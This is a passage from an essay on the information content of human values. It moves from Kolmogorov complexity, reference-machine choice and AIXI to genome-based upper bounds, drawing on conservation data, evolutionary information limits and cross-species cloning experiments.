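Leike and Hutter also show that AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000, can behave completely differently under two reference machines even when the machines have short interpreters for each other. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly, but some researchers treat it as a standard for perfect intelligence.

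The choice of reference machine has a limited effect when the task is only to predict a computable sequence. The number of mistakes is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, and switching machines changes this limit only by a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that no theorem of this kind is possible for AIXI, which also chooses actions.

The proof takes any computable way of behaving, such as doing nothing, and builds a machine that makes AIXI stick to it. On this machine, the environment with the most weight looks ordinary as long as the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever if it does anything else. AIXI therefore does nothing, unless the expected reward from doing nothing falls below a low threshold. Because it never tries anything else, it never sees evidence that the punishment is not real. In Leike and Hutter's example, an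 agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. A suitably bad machine can make it follow a rule that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

This kind of rigging needs very few bits. If the threshold is a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine can imitate the good one after about ten bits. For the good machine to imitate the bad one, it needs an interpreter containing roughly a self-interpreter, the rule for behaving and the threshold. For a rule as simple as doing nothing, on a machine like Tromp's, that might take several hundred bits. A constant of this size can determine everything the agent does, even though it is negligible beside a million-bit description of human values.

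Extra exploration can fix the problem, but the agent would have to try actions that it has good reason to consider extremely harmful or dangerous. The problem doesn't affect the description length of human values, since AIXI receives its rewards from outside. But it is a warning to anyone who wants to use program length to decide what to believe or do, including those who hope to infer people's values from their behaviour by choosing the simplest explanation in a "reasonable" language.

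### Green, grue and the limits of convergence

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in ordinary language. In 1955 Nelson Goodman introduced the word "grue" for anything that is either green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so past observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Choosing green as the simpler hypothesis depends on the vocabulary we start with. English speakers need a clause about observation to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word for the opposite combination would need one to define "green".

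*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives an example in which the choice of reference machine changes the prediction. After a row of ten zeros, most people expect another zero. On a natural machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second program is shorter, so a predictor that gives more weight to shorter programs predicts a one.

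How much the choice of reference machine matters depends on what the description length is used for. The clause that turns green into grue is short, so translating between the two languages might take a few dozen bits, a trivial addition to a long description. But in Solomonoff's theory of prediction, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a 20-bit difference changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about a million.

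Neth argues that two common replies to objections against these priors conflict. One is that the choice of machine stops mattering with experience, because any two of the priors almost surely give the same predictions in the long run. The other is that although no computer can calculate such a prior, we can use an approximation. But for any computable prior, one can construct a computable sequence to which it gives probability zero. The construction, which Hilary Putnam published in 1963, checks at each step which bit has the higher probability under the prior and writes down the other one. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will ever agree. Shared evidence may even drive them towards complete disagreement. One could require all approximations to give probability zero to the same sequences, but that would rule out some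 computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

Neth's dilemma is a serious problem for a universal theory of prediction, but it doesn't affect the invariance theorem. The reply from long-run agreement is little help with human values anyway, because it concerns a predictor that receives more and more data, while the complexity of one object on one machine is a fixed number. More evidence may improve people's estimates of that number, but it won't reduce the difference between two machines. That difference becomes unimportant only if the object is large compared with the interpreters.

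### Human values compared with diamonds

Comparing two complexities may be safer than relying on a single number. Yudkowsky uses such a comparison to separate the complexity-of-value thesis from the weaker claim that intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI is good. If an agent that pursued what is valuable were barely more complex than one that maximised the amount of diamond, building a good AI might not be especially hard, even though bad ones were possible. The thesis implies that the difference in complexity is large.

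Let d be a description of the diamond goal, and let g be the gap between the two goals on machine U, so that g = K(v) − K(d). On moving to V, the description of human values can become shorter by at most a bits, and the description of the diamond goal can become longer by at most b. Therefore

K′(v) − K′(d) ≥ g − (a + b).

If g is greater than a + b, human values are more complex on both machines. Otherwise, the order may reverse.

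Suppose, for illustration, that human values take a million bits in binary lambda calculus and the diamond goal takes 10,000. A Lisp interpreter written in binary lambda calculus takes 163,654 bits, and a binary lambda calculus interpreter written in Lisp might take 10,000. Switching to Lisp could then shrink the gap of 990,000 bits by at most 173,654, to 816,346. If human values took only 60,000 bits, the gap would be 50,000, and the theorem would no longer determine which description is longer in Lisp. On the rigged machine V, human values take one bit and the diamond goal takes 10,001, so the order reverses.

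A large gap can reverse only if the interpreters are at least as long as the gap. So when someone presents a decoder on which human values come out simpler than diamonds, the practical test is how long the decoder's own description is on an ordinary computer. An English-speaking reader is such a decoder, since "be good" is a shorter instruction than "make diamonds", but an interpreter that made an ordinary computer understand English as a person does would be enormous.

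Even to specify the diamond goal, a computer needs some way to recognise carbon atoms and the bonds between them, and an agent also needs a method of planning. Human values need a physical description of the world as well, so it may be fairer to give both goals the same model of the world, without counting its bits, and compare their conditional complexities. That could change the gap a great deal. A detailed model of the world would include human beings, and with people already described, human values might take far fewer bits to specify. The diamond goal's description was already short, so it has less room to shrink.

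No one has measured g for any of these cases. Showing that g is large would require a lower limit for human values, so the evidence for a large g can only be indirect. If g were a few hundred bits, two people using different ordinary programming languages could reach opposite answers without either making a mistake.

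## The genome as an upper bound

An upper limit on the complexity of human values needs only one description that works, and the genome looks like one. A fertilised egg contains no list of likes and dislikes, yet it grows into someone who likes sugar and dislikes pain, and biologists know how long its DNA is. The genome bound is the argument that innate human values can't hold more information than that DNA:

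1. Development builds innate values. They are features of a growing brain, and nobody has to learn them. (People who think that learning supplies most of what adults care about can accept this premise. They object to applying the conclusion to values that aren't innate.)
2. The genome specifies development. Critics who point out that DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, or that chance affects how a brain grows, are attacking this premise.
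3. The human genome holds at most about 6.2 billion bits. Disputes about junk DNA and the limits of evolution concern this premise, and they are mostly about how far to lower the figure.
4. Innate values therefore hold at most about 6.2 billion bits.

The conclusion follows by the accounting rule. Let g be the genome, let D be a decoder made up of an egg cell and the surroundings it needs, and let v be the innate values of the person who grows from it. Then

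K(v|D) ≤ |g| + c,

where c is the length of an instruction for picking the values out of the finished person. D comes after the bar because the argument doesn't charge for the cell. Nor is c obviously small, since someone has to say which features of a brain count as its values.

In the video game Minecraft, a program generates an entire landscape from a single number called a seed. For anyone who has the program, the seed is a full description of the landscape, even though the landscape is much larger. Some people overlook this when they compare DNA to a seed and infer that an organism can be far more complex than its genome, so they accept the premises but deny that the conclusion follows. Suppose a player wants a certain arrangement of blocks at a chosen spot, and specifying it takes 100 bits. The player would have to search about 2¹⁰⁰ seeds to find it, and if seeds are only 64 bits long,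 almost certainly none of them produces it. Similarly, protein folding makes it hard to predict which body a genome will produce, but it doesn't add information about what the body should be like.

### Counting the bits

DNA has four chemical letters, which come in pairs. Each letter determines its partner, so a pair takes only two bits to record. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion pairs, or 6.2 billion bits. That is 775 megabytes, a little more than a CD-ROM holds.

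Everyone has two nearly identical copies of the genome, one from each parent. Counting both in full gives 1.55 gigabytes, which overstates the information in them. If the copies differ at one position in a thousand, there are 3.1 million differences. By the formula used for the exceptions in the fruit ranking, locating each difference takes about 11.4 bits, and naming the changed letter takes another 1.6. The second copy therefore adds only about five megabytes.

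Programs designed to compress DNA typically shorten a single copy of the genome by only about a fifth. *HRCM*, a paper on a compressor of that name, explains that general-purpose compressors, the kind that make zip files, do poorly because they don't exploit the peculiarities of genomes. At least half of the genome consists of dead transposable elements, stretches of DNA that once copied themselves from place to place. Compressors can save only so much space on these repeats because most are old, and each has picked up random mutations of its own, which no compressor can shorten.

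A genome can be compressed into a much smaller file if the decoder already has a similar genome. *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks* tests programs that compress human DNA using a gorilla's as a reference. The compressed size is an upper estimate of the human DNA's conditional complexity given the gorilla's. One commenter on LessWrong put the compressed human genome at about 70 megabytes, but didn't say what data the decompressor already had.

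A compressor also has to reproduce every letter in the genome, including those that do nothing. Any working genome will do for building a human being, so a better question is how many letters matter.

### The share that natural selection preserves

Mutations occur throughout the genome. Carriers of harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so over millions of years, the stretches of DNA where mutations are harmful change less than they would by chance. Biologists call this purifying selection. They detect it by comparing species, using the remains of ancient transposable elements to estimate how fast DNA changes without selection.

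In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) aligned the genomes of 240 species and scored each position by how much less it varied than expected. They compared these scores with those of the ancient elements and estimated that selection has preserved at least 332 million base pairs, or 10.7% of the human genome. They could identify only 101 million of these positions individually, and 80% of those lie outside protein-coding regions.

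*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) estimates how much DNA selection protects by looking for missing insertions and deletions. In DNA that selection ignores, the distances between neighbouring insertions and deletions follow a predictable pattern. Real genomes have more long stretches without any than this pattern predicts, and the excess shows how much DNA is protected. Closely related species share more protected DNA than distant ones, which suggests that species gain and lose functional DNA over time. Extrapolating to the present gives an estimate of 8.2% for the protected share of the human genome, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. Only 2.2% of the genome has stayed protected in both humans and mice since their lineages separated.

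| What is counted | Base pairs | Megabytes at two bits each |
|---|---|---|
| both parental copies | 6.2 billion | 1,550 |
| one copy | 3.1 billion | 775 |
| conserved share, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues | 332 million | 83 |
| conserved share, Rands and colleagues | 253 million | 63 |

The conserved share is only a rough proxy for function, because comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful recently or is under very weak selection. The ENCODE project, a survey of biochemical activity in human DNA, used a broader definition and labelled about 80% of the genome functional because at least one of its tests detected activity there. But such activity may do nothing for the organism. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, points out that 88% of the 15.6 million sites where regulatory proteins bind to DNA show no conservation, which suggests that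 most of this binding has no effect on how genes work.

Two bits per conserved base is probably too many. The genome uses three bases, or six bits, to encode each amino acid in a protein. But there are only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, and choosing among 21 options takes about 4.4 bits, so different base sequences can encode the same protein. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, give this redundancy as one reason conserved regions likely hold less than two bits per base. Another reason is that evolution often copies a gene and then alters the copy. Both versions may be essential, but given the first, describing the second requires only the alterations.

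### How much could concern the brain

Some of the most highly conserved DNA seems to concern the brain. *Platypus and echidna genomes reveal mammalian biology and evolution* identifies highly conserved DNA elements specific to mammals, totaling about 14 million base pairs. About 90% of these elements lie outside protein-coding regions, and the genes associated with them are disproportionately involved in processes such as brain development. *Distinct selective forces and Neanderthal introgression shaped genetic diversity* reports that two groups of genes linked to neurodevelopmental disorders tolerate fewer mutations than other genes. Neither result shows how much of the total concerns the brain.

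The brain's share is hard even to define, because many genes have several uses. For example, nerve cells and kidney cells both need a protein that pumps out sodium. If we counted every gene in full for each organ that uses it, the organs' shares would add up to far more than 100%. Suppose that 60% of conserved DNA affects the brain and 10% affects only the brain. The 60% figure is relevant to describing a brain from scratch, while 10% is closer to what the brain adds for a decoder that already has a description of the rest of the body.

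The whole conserved share of the genome can serve as an upper limit on the complexity of innate values, but this doesn't show that values are simple. If 1% of the 332 million conserved base pairs concerned what people want, that would be about 830 kilobytes, the length of a substantial novel. Even this small share is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could fit human values into a page of Python.

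### How much information evolution can keep

Another way to limit the useful information in a genome is to ask how much evolution could maintain. Copying errors destroy information, and selection restores it by removing the damaged copies. Imagine a text of L letters, each of which has a chance μ of changing whenever someone copies it. If people make T copies, the expected number of perfect ones is

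T(1 − μ)ᴸ.

If a text yields fewer than one perfect copy on average, the original will eventually be lost. When each text is copied T times with an error rate of μ per letter, the longest text that can last has about (ln T)/μ letters, where ln is the natural logarithm. With ten copies and a 1% error rate, that is about 230 letters. A text of 280 letters would average 0.6 perfect copies. Doubling the maximum length at the same error rate would require squaring the number of copies.

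Evolution can reduce the rate of copying errors, but with diminishing returns. If every mutation were fatal, cutting the share of offspring with a mutation from 10% to 1% would save 9% of all offspring, while cutting it from 1% to 0.1% would save only 0.9%. In a population of N individuals, chance outweighs selection when an advantage is much smaller than 1/N, so at some point selection can no longer reduce the error rate.

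Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate the limit for mammals in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death, however mild the harm, because a milder mutation spreads further before it kills anyone. If selection removes about half of each generation, it supplies one bit per generation. With one copying error per hundred million bases, selection could then maintain at most 100 million useful bases, or 25 megabytes.

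Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it failed to reproduce the limit. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains that one death can remove many mutations, because the individuals with the most mutations are the most likely to die. Suppose a genome has G useful bases, so each copy gains Gμ new mutations. If individuals carry n mutations on average, the number varies by roughly √n between them, and removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √n. Gains and losses balance when Gμ = √n, or n = (Gμ)². Selection fails only when n approaches G, which happens when G is around 1/μ². For mammals this is 10¹⁶ bases, about three million times the length of the human genome. The calculation assumes random mating and perfect removal of the least fit, so its bound is far too high, but it shows that the 25-megabyte limit doesn't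 follow, and Yudkowsky withdrew that figure.

Biologists have had a similar argument about harmful mutations. *The Case for Junk DNA* argues that at most about 10% of the genome can be functional, because each person has 70 to 150 new mutations and the population can sustain only about 2 to 10 harmful ones per person per generation. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, reject limits of this kind. Some earlier calculations compared the average person with an ideal one who had no harmful mutations, but no such person would ever be born. If the whole genome were functional and each mutation lowered fitness by up to 1%, the ideal person would be an absurd 79 trillion times as fit as the average, while the fittest individual likely to exist among a billion people would be only about seven times as fit. The estimate of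 roughly a tenth therefore has to rest on comparisons between species.

Theories about how fast information accumulates have changed similarly. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, calculated the information gained from the fitness a population loses while better gene variants replace older ones. Kimura put this loss at 0.199, and dividing by ln 2 gives about 0.29 bits per generation. Over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, when many of the main animal groups appeared, the total came to around 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes), an average of 0.2 bits a year.

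Hledík and colleagues show that the rate could be much higher. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds of different outcomes. If all four letters would be equally likely at some position without selection, and selection makes one of them certain, the position holds two bits. If selection only makes that letter somewhat more likely, the position holds a fraction of a bit. They prove that the gain per generation is at most

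k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents. Kimura's limit lacked the factor N.

The difference comes from weak selection. If only the carriers of a new variant can reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but the population gains only one bit per unit of cost. Weaker selection leaves more to chance and can gain up to N bits for the same cost. With N = 10,000 individuals, k = 2 and a modest cost of C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. A million generations could add 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, which is about a tenth of the genome's capacity. The researchers doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably strong and costly, and changing conditions may have undone earlier gains.

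Weak selection is also the most efficient way to keep information. In one simulation, 40 individuals had 1,000 sites with two possible variants each. Selection barely affected any single site, so each held only 0.088 bits, but together they held 88 bits. This depends partly on sex, which reshuffles genes. Without reshuffling, the limit is on the order of (ln N)/μ bits, similar to the limit for the copied text.

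Nobody has proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain. In typical populations, the formula for weak selection allows more information than the genome can hold. Some human DNA that shows no sign of conservation could therefore hold a good deal of information spread thinly over many sites. Figures of 63 or 83 megabytes are reasonable estimates of the useful amount, but the only firm limit is the length of the DNA.

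### The comparison with Microsoft Word

A popular essay on LessWrong argues that a human being is simpler than Microsoft Word, because Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes and the human genome 1.55. Counting only the tenth of the genome that natural selection maintains reduces the figure to 155 megabytes, or about 78 if we count one parental copy instead of two.

The essay is right that a genome can be very short compared with what it builds. Each kidney contains about a million copies of a filtering unit called the nephron, and the genome doesn't need a separate description for each one. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards food and repairs its own outer envelope, yet its genome is about five million base pairs, or 1.25 megabytes, which would fit on a floppy disk.

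But none of this shows that a human is simpler than Word. A program's size on disk is only an upper limit on its complexity, and software companies have little reason to keep their programs short. One reader remembered Word arriving on about ten floppy disks, which hold about 14 megabytes. The shooting game .kkrieger, whose programmers did care about size, has detailed textures and a full soundtrack but takes up less than 100 kilobytes. The essay also excludes the useless nine-tenths of the genome but nothing from Word. The two figures assume different decoders as well, since Word needs a processor and an operating system, and a genome needs a cell. Without a lower limit for Word, nobody can say which of the two has the shorter description. The essay admits that it uses Kolmogorov complexity loosely, and its main point, that evolution produces remarkably compact designs, doesn't depend on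 which is shorter.

The comparison is more useful for showing what the genome bound leaves out. As another reader pointed out, nobody could use Word's code to recreate the documents people have written in it. The bound applies to what humans share before they learn anything, and genetic differences between individuals add only a few megabytes. An adult's values also depend on experience, which supplies information that isn't in the DNA. Identical twins may grow up to love different people and believe in different gods, and the genome bound doesn't limit how much information those differences contain.

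## What the cell adds when it reads the genome

The genome bound leaves out any information that the egg supplies. Someone who received the human genome as a computer file, with no egg, womb or knowledge of chemistry, could not grow a person from it. Several readers of the LessWrong essay that compared a human being with Microsoft Word objected on these grounds. One wrote that aliens with a piece of human DNA would also need to know how to interpret it, and guessed that lizard DNA in a human egg and womb would not grow into a lizard. If the missing information runs to gigabytes, the 63 to 83 megabytes of conserved DNA put no real limit on how complex innate values can be.

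A fair count has to include the decoder, but only once. The genome contains the genes for most of the cell's machinery, so adding a full description of a cell to the length of the genome would count much of the same information twice. What matters is K(D|g), the length of the shortest description of the decoder D for someone who already has the genome g. If v is a person's innate values, then

K(v) ≤ |g| + K(D|g) + c.

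The program behind this formula contains the genome, uses it to help set up a simulated egg and womb, lets the egg develop, and extracts the innate values from the resulting person. The constant c covers that last step.

### What the decoder contains

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), a paper on how DNA encodes an organism's form, the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney discuss what the egg contributes. They compare development to baking, where the recipe doesn't have to include the chemistry of the oven. The genome likewise doesn't have to specify physics, including the forces that fold proteins and shape tissues. Those forces are very hard to simulate, but the laws behind them are short, and they are the same for a human, a lizard and a stone.

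The genetic code is short too. It assigns each of the 64 possible triplets of DNA letters to one of 20 amino acids or to a stop signal, so writing it out as a table takes 64 × log₂ 21, or about 281 bits. Nearly all living things use the same table, and the human genome includes genes for the molecules that apply it.

| Part of the decoder | Its own description | Does the genome specify it? | Specific to humans? |
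|---|---|---|---|
| physics and chemistry | short | no | no |
| the genetic code | 281 bits | yes | no |
| machinery for copying and reading DNA | long | yes | mostly not |
| proteins and RNA stored in the egg | long | yes, in the mother | partly |
| chemical marks on the DNA | possibly long | mostly, in the parents | partly |
| DNA in the mitochondria | about 33,000 bits | no, it is separate DNA | partly |
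| physical layout of the egg | unknown | partly | unknown |
| the womb | long | yes, in the mother | partly |

Mitochondria supply the cell with energy and have their own small genome, which people inherit through the egg. Nothing in the table is obviously about what people want. The womb comes closest, since hormones there affect the growing brain, but human DNA guided the development of the glands that release them.

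The genome specifies most of the long items. Mitchell and Cheney note that the previous generation's DNA directed both the proteins in the egg and the marks on the chromosomes. This is circular, because the genome specifies an egg only if a cell is already there to read it. Programmers face the same problem when a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) is written in the language it translates. They start with a crude compiler written some other way and use it to translate the good one. For the genome, the question is how crude the starting cell could be. Biologists have approached it by putting DNA into cells it didn't come from.

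### Genome transplants in bacteria

In *Genome transplantation in bacteria* (2007), Lartigue, Glass and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute extracted the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*, removed almost all the protein from it, and transferred the naked DNA into cells of a related species, *Mycoplasma capricolum*. The donor genome carried a gene for resistance to tetracycline, an antibiotic that killed the cells without the gene. Scientific American's *Genome Swap Turns One Microbe into Another* gives the success rate as roughly one cell in 150,000. The survivors had no detectable DNA from the recipient species and matched the donor species on several tests.

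Three years later the institute repeated the transplant with DNA made from a computer file. Gibson, Glass and colleagues (2010), in *Creation of a bacterial cell controlled by a chemically synthesized genome*, designed a genome of 1.08 million base pairs, which takes 270 kilobytes to store. They ordered it as 1,078 short pieces, joined them inside yeast cells, and put the assembled genome into *M. capricolum*. The new cells made almost the same set of proteins as natural *M. mycoides*, and a clearly different set from the recipient species. After 30 divisions, dilution alone would have left a typical descendant with no protein molecules from the original cell.

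Only a sequence of letters, stored in a file, passed from the donor species to the new cells, so whatever made them *M. mycoides* was in that sequence. The sequence also had to be accurate, and the project failed for weeks because one base pair was missing from an essential gene. But swapping genomes can only locate the information that differs between two species. These two are close relatives, and whatever they share could have come from the recipient cell.

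In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Peksaglam Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested how much the recipient has to supply. They treated *M. capricolum* with a drug that ties the two strands of DNA together, so that the cell can't copy its genome. The treatment cut the number of viable recipients about a millionfold, but the average number of successful transplants per attempt fell only from 68 to 25. As a check, the researchers gave treated cells a small ring of DNA that cells take up only if they can still copy DNA, and none took it up. They concluded that the transplanted genomes had revived dead cells, and suggested that starting a cell may require only the machinery for reading genes and making proteins.

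The method still works only within one group of mycoplasmas, and it succeeds less often as the species become more distantly related. *Negative Feedback and Transcriptional Overshooting in a Regulatory Network* suggests this may be because the recipient's regulatory molecules have to control the new genome until it has built its own. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith I* compares genome and cell to a key and a lock. Even if a lock rejects most keys, someone who has the right key can work out most of the lock from it. So the failures show that genome and cell must match, but not that the cell holds much information that the genome lacks.

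### Eggs from another species

Unlike a bacterium, an animal egg has to start a whole body. *Cross-species cloning* (Sun, 2013) describes experiments that put nuclei from common carp into goldfish eggs whose own nuclei had been removed. The experiments produced seven fish. Their nuclear DNA came entirely from carp, but the number of segments in the embryos followed the goldfish pattern, and the adults' vertebra counts were in the goldfish range.

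This is good evidence that an egg can affect the form of a body, although seven fish are a small sample. The effect involves little information. If a fish could have any of 16 numbers of vertebrae, choosing one would take four bits. The effect may also come indirectly from goldfish DNA, because the goldfish genome had directed the making of those eggs and the carp's mitochondrial DNA gradually disappeared from the embryos. Breeding the clones would help settle this, because carp nuclei would direct the making of their eggs. If the next generation had the carp number of vertebrae, the goldfish genome was probably the source. If the goldfish number persisted, something outside the nucleus must be passing it on.

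Most such embryos die early. In some other pairings of related fish, 0.9% to 3.2% of the eggs grew into adults. Embryos that combined goldfish with tilapia, a much more distant relative, stopped developing as hollow balls of cells. Sun also reports crosses between zebrafish and Chinese rare minnows in both directions. Both crosses gave the embryos the same mixture of nuclear genes, but the embryos developed differently depending on which species supplied the egg. Of about 3,000 gene fragments, 24 differed in activity between the two crosses. Suppressing one of the affected genes in normal embryos produced defects like those in the cross where its activity was low.

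One ant species makes a similar swap naturally. Juvé, Lutrat and colleagues (2025), in *One mother for two species via obligate cross-species cloning in ants*, found that *Messor ibericus* queens lay eggs that hatch into males of two species, their own and *Messor structor*. The two species separated more than five million years ago. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *These Ant Queens Seem to Defy Biology*, researchers think the queens remove their own genetic material from some eggs and leave only that of *M. structor* sperm. Males from the same mother look different, with one kind very hairy and the other almost hairless, according to University of Montpellier's *Sexual Domestication*. Sciworthy reports that the cloned males have less hair than wild *M. structor* males, so the egg may still have some influence. But the clones are now a separate lineage, so their own genes could also explain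 the difference.

### Patterns that cells inherit without DNA

A clear case of inheritance outside DNA comes from *Paramecium*, a single-celled creature covered in rows of tiny beating hairs. Each hair grows from an anchor called a basal body. Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn produced cells in which some rows faced the wrong way, and the descendants kept the reversed rows although their genes had not changed. *Origins of cellular geometry* explains that the cell builds each new basal body at a fixed angle to an existing one, so a reversed row grows by adding reversed units. *Motile Cilia* adds that the structures the cells later built around the basal bodies also matched the reversed rows.

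In another experiment, two cells read the same genes but produce different descendants. Two mating *Paramecium* cells sometimes fail to separate and become a double cell with two sets of structures. *Polarity in Ciliate Models* reports that when a double cell mates with a normal one, the partners exchange nuclei and end up with identical nuclear genes, but each still passes its own form, double or normal, to its descendants.

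These experiments show that organisms inherit more than their DNA, and they give some idea of how much more. The direction a row faces takes one bit to specify, as does whether the body is single or double. A cell with 100 rows could therefore pass on about 100 bits, while the DNA of even a small bacterium holds more than a million. *The Transformation Experiment of Frederick Griffith II* calls *Paramecium* and its relative *Tetrahymena* the only major surviving concrete examples of non-genetic inheritance through the body of the cell. No one has found such a pattern that affects human drives. It would have to survive in the egg and then influence particular circuits in a brain that doesn't exist yet.

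### Useful design and the search for seeds

The main reply to the decoder objection in the LessWrong discussion doesn't depend on these experiments. It is the Minecraft argument again, with the cell in place of the game's program: however complicated a decoder is, it doesn't supply useful design for free. The argument needs the decoder to be fixed before anyone picks the target. If the target is then one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely possibilities, the chance that any 64-bit seed gives it is at most

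2⁶⁴ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻³⁶,

or about one in 69 billion.

As an example, the commenter who made this argument noted that a malnourished animal burns less energy to keep warm, apparently because of an inborn connection between two particular groups of nerve cells in the brain. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours this connection over thousands of useless ones, such as one that gave hungry animals goosebumps. If there were 1,000 groups to choose from, picking the two to connect would take about 20 bits, and those bits have to come from somewhere. The same commenter compared the genome to a spy's note that contains only the number 85. An officer who intercepts it can't tell what it means, but can tell that it adds little to what the recipient already knows.

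The calculation assumes that the decoder was fixed without regard to the target. That assumption would fail for the spy's note if spy and recipient had agreed on a codebook, in which 85 might stand for a plan that fills a hundred pages. Evolution shaped cells and genomes together, so the cell could be such a codebook, like a reference machine rigged to print a chosen text. However, evolution usually changes a cell by changing the genes that build it, and the genome bound already counts those. Only features that cells pass on without DNA could hold information that the bound misses. Natural selection could accumulate information in these features only if, like DNA, they came in many versions that cells copied reliably.

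The argument also fails for targets that the decoder produces easily. If one seed in 1,000 gives the desired result, that result takes about 1,000 tries to find and ten bits to specify, however elaborate it looks. Surface tension makes droplets round without any instructions, and the bias towards symmetrical protein clusters is another example. Some features of motivation might also be easy to produce. Many nerve cells respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, so a tendency to get bored may need few instructions of its own. But when the laws of physics make something easy to produce, its total description is also short, because the laws themselves are short.

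So the reply works only if the part of the decoder that isn't in the DNA has a short description. The calculation alone can't establish this, but together with the experiments it makes a strong case. Random events in the womb don't change the conclusion. They make identical twins differ slightly, and describing one twin exactly would take many extra bits, but they can't explain a drive that nearly all humans share.

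### Do genes carry a special kind of information?

Some philosophers of biology reject the division between message and decoder. Developmental systems theory, which Susan Oyama set out in *The Ontogeny of Information*, treats the genome as one resource among several that an organism inherits. The others include the cell, its surroundings and, in some species, culture. A change in any of them can change how the organism develops, so the theory gives none of them special status.

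Paul Griffiths, another defender of the theory, points out that information in the engineer's sense is symmetrical. When either the genes or the environment stays the same, the one that varies carries the information about the body. In some reptiles, for example, nest temperature determines whether an egg becomes male or female, so the bit for sex comes from the environment. Biologists are therefore making a choice when they call DNA the message and everything else the channel.

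Critics of the theory have defended a special role for genes in two main ways. The biologist John Maynard Smith argued that genes carry instructions in a stronger sense, because natural selection chose them for their effects. This doesn't single out DNA, since selection can also act on other things that organisms inherit. The philosopher Kenneth Waters argued that DNA has more specific effects. A cell needs the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA as much as it needs the DNA, but changing the enzyme mostly affects how much RNA the cell makes, while changing the DNA can produce any of a vast number of molecules. Defenders of the theory reply that cells can cut and join the same RNA in different ways, so other molecules also help determine its sequence. However, the genome specifies most of those molecules too.

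Description length supports part of each side's case. Oyama and Griffiths are right that the total has to include everything the organism needs, and that the mathematics doesn't reserve the word "message" for DNA. But an organism can need a resource without getting many bits from it. An embryo can't live without oxygen, yet "supply oxygen" is a short instruction. DNA stands out because it has billions of positions that can vary separately and that cells copy accurately. Culture may be the other large store of information, but it mostly affects people after birth, through learning.

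Mitchell and Cheney find developmental systems theory too vague to build models with. They propose instead that the genome works like the compressed code in a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that can generate new images. One half of the network compresses each training picture, say of a horse, into a short list of numbers, and the other half learns to turn such lists back into pictures. Given a new list, the second half produces a picture of a new horse. In the analogy, evolution compresses and the growing embryo decodes. No single number represents the horse's legs, just as no single gene represents a kidney, and random variation produces individuals that differ but are recognisably of one kind.

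Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo, unlike an image generator, builds its own decoders as it grows, and that the genome stores information about that machinery as well as about the organism's form. The DNA is therefore more like the list of numbers and most of the unpacking network in one file. This difference matters because taking the analogy literally would undermine the genome bound. In an image generator, the short list holds very little, and most of the information about horses is in the unpacking half, which may have millions of adjustable numbers. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the genome and the egg together could be called the generative model, but they still give the genome a distinctive role as a store of information.

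### An estimate of the decoder's share

No one has measured K(D|g). One participant in the LessWrong discussion was asked to imagine a C program that simulates a human being down to individual DNA letters. They said they would be surprised if everything except the genome took more than one to ten megabytes, and thought the main obstacle was computing power. That was a guess, but adding up the parts gives a similar figure.

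A simulation doesn't need the position of every molecule in the egg, because molecules move constantly and an embryo that depended on their exact positions would rarely develop. If the egg contains 20,000 kinds of molecule and the amount of each takes ten bits to record, the full list takes 25 kilobytes. Listing the amounts separately for 100 regions of the egg would take 2.5 megabytes. The most common chemical mark on human DNA can attach at about 28 million sites. Recording whether it is present at each site on both parents' copies would take seven megabytes if none of the pattern could be predicted from the genome. Recording the levels of 1,000 substances in the womb for each of 40 weeks would take another 50 kilobytes.

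| Part | Low estimate (kilobytes) | High estimate (kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|
| physics and chemistry | 10 | 100 |
| contents of the egg | 25 | 2,500 |
| marks on the DNA | 0 | 7,000 |
| mitochondrial DNA | 4 | 4 |
| supplies from the womb | 50 | 50 |
| total | 89 | 9,654 |

A reasonable range for the decoder is therefore about 0.1 to 10 megabytes. That is between 0.1% and 14% of the combined size of the decoder and the 63 to 83 megabytes of conserved DNA. The high estimate is generous, since it includes much that the genome determines, but it could still be too low if the egg has inherited structure that nobody has noticed.

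Growing a mouse would also require most of these bits. The part specific to human values could be close to zero. If eggs influenced human drives the way goldfish eggs influence vertebrae, at about four bits per trait, a hundred such effects would add about 400 bits.

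## How genes specify innate drives

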